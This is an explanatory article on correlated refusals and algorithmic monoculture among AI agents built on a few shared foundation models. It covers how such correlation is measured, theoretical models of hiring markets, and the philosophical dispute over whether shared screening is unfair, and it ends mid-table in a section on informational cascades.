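# Correlated refusals when many AI agents share a few underlying models

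## What correlated refusal is and how it is measured

Refusals by different AI agents are correlated when they fall on the same people or requests more often than they would if each agent decided independently. This has become a practical issue because companies increasingly let AI agents decide whom to interview, lend to, serve or trade with, and many of these agents run on the same few models.

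Suppose a person applies for jobs at ten firms, and at each one an AI agent decides whether a recruiter will see the application. Four of the agents run on model A, three on model B and three on model C. If all agents on the same model judge the applicant the same way, the applicant has only three chances, not ten. If model A marks the applicant down for a two-year gap in their work history, for example, they lose four applications at once. The rejection letters would not show that the same model made all four decisions.

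This case raises three separate questions: whether the refusals are correlated, whether one firm's refusal causes the next firm to refuse, and whether either process shuts more people out of the market. A yes to one doesn't settle the others. Even if the refusals are correlated or one causes another, the number of people shut out may not rise, because the interview this applicant lost may have gone to somebody else.

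A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which many companies build their own products and agents. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An AI agent is a system built on a model that makes decisions or takes actions for a person or company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, uses a stricter definition, under which an agent must work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks. A tool that only scores résumés would not meet the last requirement. The broader definition suits this subject better, because a rejection by such a tool affects the applicant just as much.

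"Refusal" covers three kinds of decision. An agent may decline a request, such as a question about poisons. It may turn down an applicant for a job or a loan. Or it may decline to deal with a counterparty, such as a seller. A false refusal occurs when a model declines a harmless request.

Researchers call the condition behind concerns about correlated refusal "algorithmic monoculture". The term originally meant that many decision-makers rely on exactly the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened it to include algorithms built in similar ways, which is now the usual meaning. The opposite is polyculture.

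### Where agents share a "no"

The model provider has the widest reach because its usage rules, and any filter it places in front of its models, apply to every product built on them, whatever the product's maker intended. Staufer makes a related point in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, saying that a price change, an outage or a safety lapse in one model could affect hundreds of agents.

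Agents that run the same version of a model share everything it learned, including in post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. How much their decisions coincide then depends on what each company does with the model. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems that share components will more often fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect on three standard fairness datasets, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. In tests with CLIP, a vision model, and RoBERTa, a language model, outcomes were more alike when the researchers froze the model and trained only a thin layer on top than when they adjusted the model's own weights. Both models are old and small by current standards. Many agents today put instructions and tools around a model that the firm never retrains,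 which if anything resembles the frozen case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also reports evidence for the hypothesis, finding that language models with shared components are more likely to give correlated outputs.

Clients of the same screening vendor do not necessarily use the same model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the hiring vendor pymetrics, which trained its classifiers on each client's own employees but used a common set of games to assess applicants for all of them. It stored each applicant's results and reused them for 330 days, so a poor performance could count against the applicant at the next employer even if that employer used a different model.

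Shared data can therefore link agents that have no model in common. The data may be examples that several models learned from, or records about a person that several agents consult, such as a credit file. Shared records affect every agent that consults them, whatever its vendor or model provider.

A firm's own instructions, such as "reject anyone without a degree", affect only that firm's applicants unless other firms write the same rule, as many do. In an interview by Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, the economist Sarah Bana describes requirements like a college degree or three years' experience as simple algorithms. These requirements can lead many employers to reject the same person without any shared software, and they did so long before AI agents existed.

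It is hard for outsiders to tell which layer produced a given refusal, and often hard for the companies involved too. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents by filling in templates. It runs only on OpenAI's models and selects among them automatically. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its clients will use Breeze, and the clients cannot inspect how the model behaves. A client whose agent turns away a customer may not know whether its own instruction, HubSpot's template or OpenAI's training was responsible.

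### How concentrated the supply is

Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2025 depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese developers with their own models. Nine of the 30 let users choose among providers. Spending records show a similar concentration. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (Ramp, 2026) reports that 43.8% of US businesses on Ramp's payment platform paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI, while at most 3.6% used open-source models.

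Finance is similarly concentrated, though OpenAI leads there. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 76% of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI, 57% Google and 35% Anthropic, and that 63% ran internal workflows on outside foundation models. In the Bank of England's survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three providers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

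The financial percentages add up to well over 100, so many firms use more than one provider. *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian's earlier analysis of Ramp's data, reported that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year before. This might mean that a single firm's decisions already draw on varied models, or only that its engineers prefer one model and its sales team another.

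In hiring, many employers rely on the same few vendors. Smith cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use automated systems to filter or rank applications. HireVue, which sells assessment software, had over 30% of the Fortune 100 as clients in 2021. By May 2023 it served more than six in ten Fortune 100 companies, as well as eight of the ten biggest federal agencies in the US, according to the two papers that Bommasani led. Jobscan (2026) finds that Workday handles hiring for over 40% of Fortune 500 companies and SAP's SuccessFactors for another 12%. Both are applicant tracking systems, which store and route applications, and a company can use one without having it score applicants. But vendors are increasingly combining tracking and scoring by buying each other. Bersin's *AI-Based Recruiting Lawsuits* lists Workday's purchases of Paradox and HiredScore, SAP's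 of SmartRecruiters and HireVue's of Modern Hire.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, describes the market for models as "highly oligopolistic" but also contested. The number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Firms that offer the best performance for a given price tend to hold that position for only a few months.

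None of these numbers measures how many decisions run through one model, and they can overstate or understate that count. A company may pay OpenAI for programming help but screen applicants with something else. Another company may pay no model provider but screen applicants through a vendor whose tool runs on GPT.

### Systemic exclusion and the baseline of independence

Figures for systemic exclusion depend on which of two definitions is used. The weaker is that every decision-maker a person applies to refuses them, and the stronger is that every decision-maker in the market would. Under the weaker definition, someone who applies once and is rejected counts as systemically excluded, so rates mean little unless they compare people who made the same number of applications.

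Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance, even if the firms share nothing. The baseline of independence is the rate of systemic exclusion expected if each decision-maker kept its own refusal rate but decided independently. It equals the product of the separate refusal rates. Bommasani and colleagues explain it with an applicant A who applies to firms X, Y and Z. The observed rate is how often all three firms reject the same A. For the baseline, one draws three other applicants, B, C and D, at random and counts how often X rejects B while Y rejects C and Z rejects D. This keeps each firm's refusal rate the same but removes any tendency for the firms to reject the same person.

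In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues turned the comparison into a ratio. For $k$ decision-makers,

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ refuse the same person})}{\Pr(\text{1 refuses}) \times \Pr(\text{2 refuses}) \times \cdots \times \Pr(k \text{ refuses})}$$

A value of 1 means that as many people are refused everywhere as would be if the decisions were independent. A value above 1 means that more people are, and 0 means that nobody is. In the paper, "failure" can mean either a misclassification or a rejection, mistaken or not. A group version of the measure uses the refusal rates of a group, such as a racial group, in place of each person's outcomes when nobody can track individuals from one firm to the next.

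Now suppose that each of the ten firms refuses 40% of applicants and that everyone applies to all ten.

| How the ten firms decide | All ten refuse | All ten accept | Ratio $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1 |
| With three independent models | 6.4% | 21.6% | about 610 |
| With ten models, pairwise correlation 0.5 | 11.2% | 26.4% | about 1,070 |
| With one model | 40% | 60% | about 3,800 |

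The top row is 0.4 multiplied by itself ten times, or about one applicant in 10,000. With three models there are only three independent judgments, so the figure is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 640 in 10,000. How the firms are divided among the models doesn't matter, as long as each model has at least one firm. A person who applied to fifty firms using the same three models would still have a 6.4% chance of being refused by all of them. With one model, an applicant refused by one firm is refused by every firm.

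The row with ten correlated models needs a little more machinery. Give each applicant a personal probability of refusal, the same at every firm, and let each firm then decide by its own draw. If these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 0.6, their average is 0.4 and the correlation between any two firms' decisions is 1/(0.4 + 0.6 + 1) = 0.5. The chance that all ten refuse (this is the beta-binomial distribution) is

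$$\frac{0.4}{1} \times \frac{1.4}{2} \times \frac{2.4}{3} \times \cdots \times \frac{9.4}{10} \approx 0.112$$

Ten models that are only moderately correlated can shut out more people than three independent models, so the number of models is a poor guide to exclusion unless one also knows how correlated they are.

In every row the average applicant receives four refusals and six acceptances. Sharing a model concentrates both refusals and acceptances on fewer people. When all the firms use one model, 60% of applicants are accepted by every firm, compared with 0.6% when the firms decide independently.

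The ratio's highest possible value depends on how many firms there are and how strict they are. For two firms that each refuse 40% of applicants, total agreement gives a ratio of only 2.5. For ten firms that each refuse 90%, it gives about 2.6, because even if the firms decided independently, 35% of applicants would be refused by every firm. A ratio of 2 could therefore mean nearly complete sharing in one market and very little in another. It makes sense to compare ratios only between markets of similar size and strictness, or to report the plain percentages alongside them.

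### Common cause, cascade and the number of places

Each factor in the beta-binomial product is the probability that an applicant is refused again after being refused by every earlier firm. The first firm refuses with probability 0.4. After one refusal the next firm refuses with probability 0.7, and after nine with probability 0.94. The probability rises because each refusal is further evidence that the applicant is of a sort that these models tend to refuse. The refusals don't influence each other, since no firm in this model knows what any other firm decided.

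This is correlation from a common cause: several agents refuse the same case because they share a model, data or a rule, without influencing one another. In a cascade, one refusal really does make later ones more likely, because others see it or because it changes the applicant's record. A rejected borrower whose application leaves a mark in a shared file is an example. (When Staufer spoke of a fault that could "cascade" across agents, the mechanism was a common cause in this sense, since every agent would get the fault directly from the model.)

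A table of who refused whom does not show whether the refusals have a common cause, such as a shared model, or form a cascade, in which one firm's refusal leads others to refuse. To distinguish them, one has to erase the first refusal, preferably in a real experiment rather than a hypothetical one, and keep everything else about the applicant the same. The later firms will decide as before if the refusals have a common cause, but some will change their decisions if there is a cascade. Hiding past refusals would therefore stop a cascade but would not help with a shared model.

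How correlation affects the number of people left out depends on the kind of decision. A threshold decision accepts everyone above a fixed standard, so the number accepted can rise or fall. The ten-firm table assumes threshold decisions, so one applicant's interview doesn't reduce another's chance of getting one. A capacity-limited decision fills a fixed number of places, so refusing one person leaves a place for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that when the numbers of jobs and candidates are both fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many do. A single hiring process can include both kinds of decision, with a pass mark at the screening stage and one vacancy at the end.

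### When everyone has a good reason to refuse

Bommasani and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who wants to practise law but has not passed the bar exam, and whom every law firm will rightly reject. Likewise, if every assistant declines to help make a nerve agent, the refusals are almost perfectly correlated and none of them is a mistake. The rate of refusal by all therefore measures how many people or requests were turned away everywhere, and a high rate is not evidence that any of the refusals was wrong.

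A ratio above 1 doesn't show that firms share a model, vendor or data, because they may all be responding to the same real difference between applicants. If half the applicants are well qualified and half are not, and each of ten firms, using its own methods, refuses 20% of the qualified and 60% of the unqualified, then each firm refuses 40% overall. All ten refuse about 0.3% of applicants, some 29 times the rate expected if their refusals were independent.

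Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that measured correlation can depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison. They re-examined which multiple-choice exam questions language models answered correctly, using one dataset of 72 models and another of 451. Earlier analyses had tested whether models agree more than their overall accuracy would predict. When Jo and colleagues also accounted for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

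That result is less reassuring about monoculture than it sounds, because the measure can miss correlation when all the models in the data are similar. When the researchers fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, the correlation among these models fell to the level of noise, then reappeared as they added models from other developers. With only similar models in the data, a question that they all get wrong for some shared reason looks the same as a hard question. Similarly, if ten agents running on one model all refuse an applicant, the applicant would look weak unless a differently built assessor disagreed.

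They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation. The analyst therefore cannot derive the baseline from the data alone and has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement count as legitimate, such as whether a gap in the work history is a real sign of a weaker candidate or part of the prejudice being measured. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to justify the choice, repeat the analysis under several reasonable baselines and, where the results differ, look for the reason.

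Comparing refusals with even the best baseline shows only how they cluster. Finding out whether they were mistakes requires learning what the refused people would have done. In the interview with Smith, Bana advises employers to let some applicants through the first stage regardless of the algorithm's decision, ideally at random, and see how they do.

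## Theories of who is left out when firms share a model

Hiring records seldom show which refusals were mistakes, but researchers can count the mistakes in a formal model because they set how good each applicant is. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, built the first such model of monoculture and found that firms can hire worse applicants after they all switch to a more accurate algorithm.

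### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a vendor's algorithm. The two firms' human evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than a human evaluator, but it gives every client the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Social welfare is the total true value of the two hires.

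If both firms use the vendor, the one that hires second gets the vendor's second-ranked candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has hired the top person on its list and needs one more. It can hire the second person on the list, or it can meet again the next day, rank everyone afresh and hire the highest-ranked person still available. Meeting again is often better, because when the two lists have different people at the top, the top candidate on the new list is on average better than the second on the old one.

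The firm that hires second also does better if its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to pass over a good candidate. When both conditions hold, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to adopt, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither adopted it. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everybody down because each driver has a reason to take it.

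Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, so a human puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

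| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm does better with the algorithm in either column, so both firms adopt it and get 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 they got before it existed. One candidate goes without a job either way. That candidate is the best one 12.4% of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% of the time when they judge independently.

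The general proof starts from the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between adopting it and keeping its own evaluator. If the firm keeps its evaluator and the rival also returns to human judgment, the firm gains, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. So at that accuracy both firms would be better off without the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but both are still worse off than if neither used it.

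In the three-candidate example, the trap exists only in a narrow range, when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm would rather keep its own evaluator. Above it, the algorithm is good enough that firms do better sharing it than evaluating independently. The known losses are also small. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in a two-firm example, and in a three-firm example the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552.

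The result also depends on how errors enter the rankings. It always holds in the Mallows model. For the more familiar case in which each candidate's score is their true value plus a random error, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove it for three candidates and errors with a Gaussian (bell-curve) or Laplacian distribution. With 15 candidates and Laplacian errors, they found a case in which the second firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. In the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing candidates one at a time, with better ones more likely to be drawn early, independence makes no difference.

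*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) settled the open question of how large the loss could get, for any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) When firms choose their advice selfishly, their hires are together worth at least half of what the best possible arrangement would give. The proof has two cases. If the candidates that rivals take before each firm's turn are worth at least half of the best total, the market has hired at least that much value. If not, candidates worth more than half of the best total are still available when the firms choose, and each firm could do at least as well as hiring its own candidate among them by switching to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. No firm wants to switch, so their actual hires must already be worth that much.

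The bound requires that every source of advice be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, and that no hire have negative value. If a bad hire can cost a firm more than they bring in, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the shared algorithm can turn a collective gain into a loss. Robert Kleinberg and his co-authors call the result reassuring, though losing half its value would seriously harm a market. The worked examples are more reassuring because their losses are far smaller. In one from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), two firms' AI agents can each read either CVs or cover letters. The share of each firm's workers who are highly productive is 73% if the agents read different documents and 69% if they read the same one.

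### Many firms and a fixed number of jobs

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a large market where both firms and applicants have preferences, rather than two firms that each hire one person and candidates who have no say in where they work. Every firm wants the applicants with the highest true values but sees only estimates, which equal the true values plus random noise. Under monoculture all firms share one estimate of each applicant, while under polyculture each firm has its own, with independent noise. Applicants' preferences over firms vary at random. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and firms would rather fill a job than leave it empty.

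The outcome is a stable matching, meaning that no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. In this model it takes a simple form. All firms set the same cutoff, make offers to everyone whose estimate exceeds it, and adjust it until every job is full. Applicants take the offer they like best. With $m$ firms, an applicant of true value $v$ gets a job with probability

$$\Pr(v + X > P_{\text{mono}}) \quad \text{or} \quad \Pr(v + \max(X_1, \ldots, X_m) > P_{\text{poly}})$$

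where the $X$s are the noise and the $P$s are the cutoffs. A single estimate decides the matter under monoculture. Under polyculture it is the applicant's best estimate anywhere, since one offer is enough.

Peng and Garg prove that the same number of people get jobs whether or not firms share a model. Applicants have only one chance to impress under monoculture, but Peng and Garg also prove that the cutoff is always lower, which makes up for the lost chances.

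In one of their simulations, there are 25 firms and half as many jobs as applicants. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the noise evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The formulas put the cutoff at 0.5 with a shared algorithm and at about 0.96 with independent ones, and give these chances:

| Applicant's true value | Shared: any job | Shared: first-choice job | Independent: any job | Independent: first-choice job |
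|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Both systems leave half of the applicants without a job, but they leave out different people. Independent evaluation excludes almost exactly the weaker half. The shared algorithm excludes one in ten of the applicants at 0.9, and their places go to weaker applicants, such as the three in ten who are hired at 0.3. Peng and Garg say that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion for well-qualified applicants, but not for applicants overall.

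Applicants who get a job fare better under monoculture. Anyone above the cutoff at one firm is above it at all 25, so they can pick their favourite. The applicant at 0.6 has a 60% chance of the ideal job under monoculture and near certainty of some job without it, so which they prefer depends on how much they fear unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan add that people with many offers may be able to bargain for higher pay, though most of the research on this concerns workers who already have a job.

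Peng and Garg also consider applicants who send different numbers of applications. Extra applications raise the chance of a job only under polyculture, where firms use different models, because each application then gets a new estimate of the applicant. Polyculture therefore favours people who can afford to apply widely. In the 2021–22 US college admissions cycle, students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared application form, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

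The finding that independent firms hire better people assumes that the noise in their estimates of applicants is what Peng and Garg call "maximum concentrating", meaning that as an applicant collects more estimates, the highest one settles near a predictable level. Suppose Alice is slightly better than Bob and the noise can never exceed 0.5. With enough firms, both applicants will get at least one estimate with noise close to 0.5, so Alice's highest estimate will almost surely beat Bob's. Gaussian noise is also maximum concentrating, as is almost any noise whose upper tail is thinner than an exponential curve's.

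The conclusion reverses when evaluation errors have a heavier tail. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that when extreme errors are common enough, adding firms makes the market approach a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance. An applicant's highest estimate then mostly reflects one firm's extreme overestimate, which any applicant could have received. A shared algorithm would do better in such a market, because its ranking still contains some information about who is good. With exponential noise, an intermediate case, adding firms makes little difference. So whether varied evaluation picks better people depends partly on how often evaluators are badly wrong, which is an empirical question.

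The models may also overstate polyculture's advantage. Hedden and Raghavan object that the 2021 and 2024 models both treat errors under polyculture as fully independent, whereas human recruiters share prejudices about looks and accents, and algorithms train on overlapping data and process the same résumés. The more the errors overlap, the closer polyculture comes to monoculture.

### Fixed places and open thresholds

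Hedden and Raghavan argue that because the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture does not increase systemic exclusion. They say that someone rejected by one firm will not necessarily be rejected by all of them, because applicants leave the pool as they are hired and the runner-up at the first firm then ranks first at the next.

Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, with Firm 1 choosing first. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C goes without a job in the two that put C last, or one time in three.

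If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. Firm 1 puts A first in two of its six rankings, and Firm 2 prefers B to C in three of its six, so C loses to A and then to B in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. In another six pairs, Firm 1 takes B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. C therefore goes without a job in 12 of the 36 pairs, again one time in three.

The equal chances come from assuming that the rankings are uninformative. With the Mallows rankings above, the best candidate misses out about 12% of the time and the worst about 60%. Whatever the rankings, the three candidates' chances of missing out add up to 100%, because there are two jobs and three people.

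Hedden and Raghavan extend the argument to groups, such as people of one race. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared algorithm shuts out a whole group only if it ranks all its members in the bottom ten. Ninety separate algorithms can shut out a group without ranking its members that low, because even a person whom every algorithm ranks second can end up jobless if each algorithm has a different favourite. If nothing is known about the algorithms, any given group is equally likely to be shut out in either system. If every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, sharing one is worse. If none does, a shared algorithm cannot shut out a group in this way, but separate algorithms still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that no general verdict is possible, and Peng and Garg's results don't provide one either, since they leave bias out.

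All this assumes a fixed number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan concede that more people would get jobs under polyculture if firms hired everyone above a fixed score. They reply that this would mean more jobs existed, and that nobody should expect varied algorithms to lower unemployment much. They allow one small exception, since firms that all pursue the same few candidates may fail to fill their vacancies.

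Sharing a model can leave more people out when firms apply a threshold, such as when banks decide whether to open a current account, because they have no fixed number of places to fill and so don't have to lower their cutoff. If two banks each refuse one applicant in three, both refuse a third of applicants when they share a model, but only a ninth when they judge independently. Similarly, when an AI assistant refuses a harmless question, nobody else gets an extra answer.

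A limit on places fixes the number of people left out only if each person can take just one place. Each firm has a limited number of interviews, but a strong applicant can attend ten. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates 20 firms that use varied language models and each interview the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. Sharing a model can therefore increase the number of people who never get an interview without changing the number who never get a job. Hedden and Raghavan recognise the one-place requirement in their example of film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize.

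Whether the total amount of credit is fixed probably varies by product and by year. Hedden and Raghavan treat it as roughly fixed, because lenders have a certain amount to lend and borrowers can carry only so much debt. That fits a lender with a set budget for mortgages. It fits much less well where a lender approves everyone above a certain score and raises money as needed, or where many lenders tighten their standards at once and total credit falls. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

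### The dispute about fairness

Even if the same number of people are left out, it may be unfair to leave them out in this way. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made the best-known argument to that effect in 2022. It has five steps:

1. One employer's arbitrary rule does not wrong the people it turns away.
2. Algorithms pick up arbitrary rules from their training data, and shared models or data spread the same rules across a whole sector.
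3. A person who falls foul of such a rule therefore loses many opportunities instead of one.
4. Losing most of the opportunities in an important part of life is a serious harm, which calls for a justification.
5. An arbitrary rule provides none.

Creel and Hellman call a rule arbitrary if it doesn't serve the employer's own aims. An example is interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. Such a rule may be foolish, but an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profit well. Racial discrimination and broken promises do wrong applicants, but for reasons other than arbitrariness.

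The second step concerns a familiar failure of machine learning. One system for diagnosing pneumonia from lung scans had learned to rely on the word "PORTABLE", which an ambulance's scanner stamped on its images, because patients who arrived by ambulance were more likely to have the disease. Creel and Hellman imagine a similar failure in hiring. If the few graduates of one college in the training data happened to be bad employees, a model might mark down everyone from that college. Those graduates could apply elsewhere if only one firm did this, but they would have no alternative if every firm did.

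Hedden and Raghavan's case concerns the third step. A shared quirk can keep a particular graduate out of every job. But if the number of jobs is fixed, removing the quirk gives that graduate a job somebody else would have had, and Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect fewer people to be left without a job overall. Creel and Hellman can answer that they object to the reason for the exclusion as well as its extent, and Peng and Garg's first paper gives them some support. When noise is well behaved, a shared algorithm leaves some strong candidates jobless because it misjudged them, while independent firms leave mostly weaker candidates jobless. For accounts, and for any other threshold decision, the third step holds in full and more people are harmed.

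Hedden and Raghavan don't need to deny the fourth step, and most moral theories would support some version of it. How much exclusion is too much, and from which opportunities, remains open. Creel and Hellman say the answer depends on how many firms use the rule and how important the opportunity is. They also think even a rule that serves the firms' interests may not be justified once the exclusion is severe enough, because profit is then a weak excuse. This claim goes well beyond a complaint about arbitrariness, and a lender that correctly predicts defaults would presumably contest it.

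In a 2025 talk for the *AI4Society Seminar* at MIT's LIDS research laboratory, Creel asked whether consistently excluding a few people because of an algorithm's quirks is unfair, and whether the answer depends on a correlation with bias. The argument she made with Hellman implies that the answer does not depend on such a correlation. The victims need not share a race, sex or other protected trait.

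Hedden and Raghavan describe a later, unpublished manuscript in which Creel draws on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject the principles behind it. In Creel's example, every firm uses the same software to decide which résumés a human recruiter will read, so some applicants never reach a human at any firm. Creel argues that these applicants could reasonably reject the system if a cheap and feasible alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than just shift it to others. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

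Several recruiters can read the same person's application, so varied or random screening can spread human attention over more people, but it cannot do the same with a fixed number of jobs. Creel's condition is therefore met for human consideration but not for employment, and the dispute is over which of the two matters.

Creel holds that an applicant has had a chance at a job only if a human considers them. Hedden and Raghavan disagree, arguing that a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. Likewise, an applicant has a chance while preparing the application, even if software later screens it out. They accept that an interview gives practice and confidence, and that having a human read one's application might be good in itself, in which case perhaps that good should be shared more evenly. But they think it is usually worth little to someone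 who doesn't get the job, especially someone who never learns that a human read the application. People who value being heard may well disagree, and the formal models can't settle the disagreement.

The exclusion objection can also be about chances rather than outcomes. One might argue that under monoculture the shared ranking determines who gets hired, so each candidate's chance of a job is either 0 or 1. Under polyculture most people have some chance in between, which seems fairer even if just as many end up jobless.

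Hedden and Raghavan reply first that the contrast is overdrawn. A shared algorithm can include randomness, and a set of fixed algorithms produces a fixed outcome once the order of hiring is settled. Under polyculture, that order affects who is left out. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B, then B is left without a job if Firm 1 chooses first, and C is if Firm 2 chooses first. With a shared ranking, the same candidate is left out whichever firm chooses first.

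Hedden and Raghavan then question whether fairness calls for intermediate chances. The philosopher John Broome argues that people with equal claims to something that cannot be divided should have equal chances of getting it. Job candidates differ in merit, so their claims are unequal, but Broome thinks that people with weaker claims should still get a chance in proportion to their claims. Hedden and Raghavan note that he offers no argument for this beyond its plausibility, and suggest that fairness may require giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim.

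Finally, they argue that even if Broome is right, monoculture might come closer to his ideal. Suppose that two candidates ought to have chances of 0.9 and 0.1. A system that gives them 1 and 0 is closer to this than one that tosses a coin. But if the algorithm favours the wrong candidate and gives them 0 and 1, the coin toss is much closer. The reply therefore works only if the shared algorithm is accurate about the person in question, which someone who complains of its quirks denies.

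An applicant's chance of a job also depends on when it is measured. In the 25-firm example, before anyone knows which errors the shared algorithm will make, an applicant at 0.6 has a 60% chance of a job and one at 0.3 has a 30% chance. This is very close to what Broome recommends. With independent firms, the first applicant has a 98% chance and the second has none. Once the shared algorithm has scored everyone, each applicant's chance under it becomes 0 or 1. The premise that monoculture takes away people's chances is therefore plausible only if chances are measured after scoring, and neither side has shown that they should be.

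The last version of the objection is about unemployment over many years. If a shared algorithm always ranks the same people at the bottom, they may be permanently unemployed, whereas under polyculture different people would be unemployed at different times. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, and that polyculture can also leave out the same person repeatedly. Suppose that Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. If each firm hires its top choice, B is jobless, and will be jobless again if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

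This part of the dispute is mostly factual and depends on how quickly scores change. At pymetrics, the vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied, an applicant kept the same game results for most of a year. Hedden and Raghavan themselves think a related objection, about exploration, may be the strongest one against monoculture. If a platform shows recruiters only its top-ranked candidates, it gets no evidence about whether it misjudged the others. In their simulations, 100 candidates competed for jobs over 200 rounds, and firms always hired whoever looked best on the evidence so far. Firms that began with separate evidence about the candidates made better hires over the whole period than firms that began with the same evidence, and their combined records identified the best candidates more reliably. Some real platforms experiment with candidates whose ability is uncertain, which weakens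 the effect. On platforms that don't, a candidate whose first score is too low by chance may never get the job that would correct it.

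## How one refusal can cause the next

In the hiring models above, no firm draws any conclusion from another firm's refusal, but real decision-makers often do. A landlord who hears that three others turned a tenant down may refuse too, without looking much further. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) argues that this can be rational. An informational cascade occurs when someone who has seen others' choices does best to copy them, whatever their own information suggests.

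### When it is rational to copy a refusal

Suppose firms decide one after another whether to deal with a seller, and half of all sellers are bad. Each firm runs its own check, which 70% of bad sellers and 30% of good ones fail. Each firm can see what earlier firms decided but not the results of their checks. A firm refuses if the seller is more likely to be bad than good. If the two are equally likely, it goes by its own check. The table shows the case of a seller whom every earlier firm has refused.

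| Firm | Chance the seller is bad, before the firm's check | If the seller fails the check | If the seller passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 84% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 93% | 70% |
| 4 | 84% | 93% | 70% |

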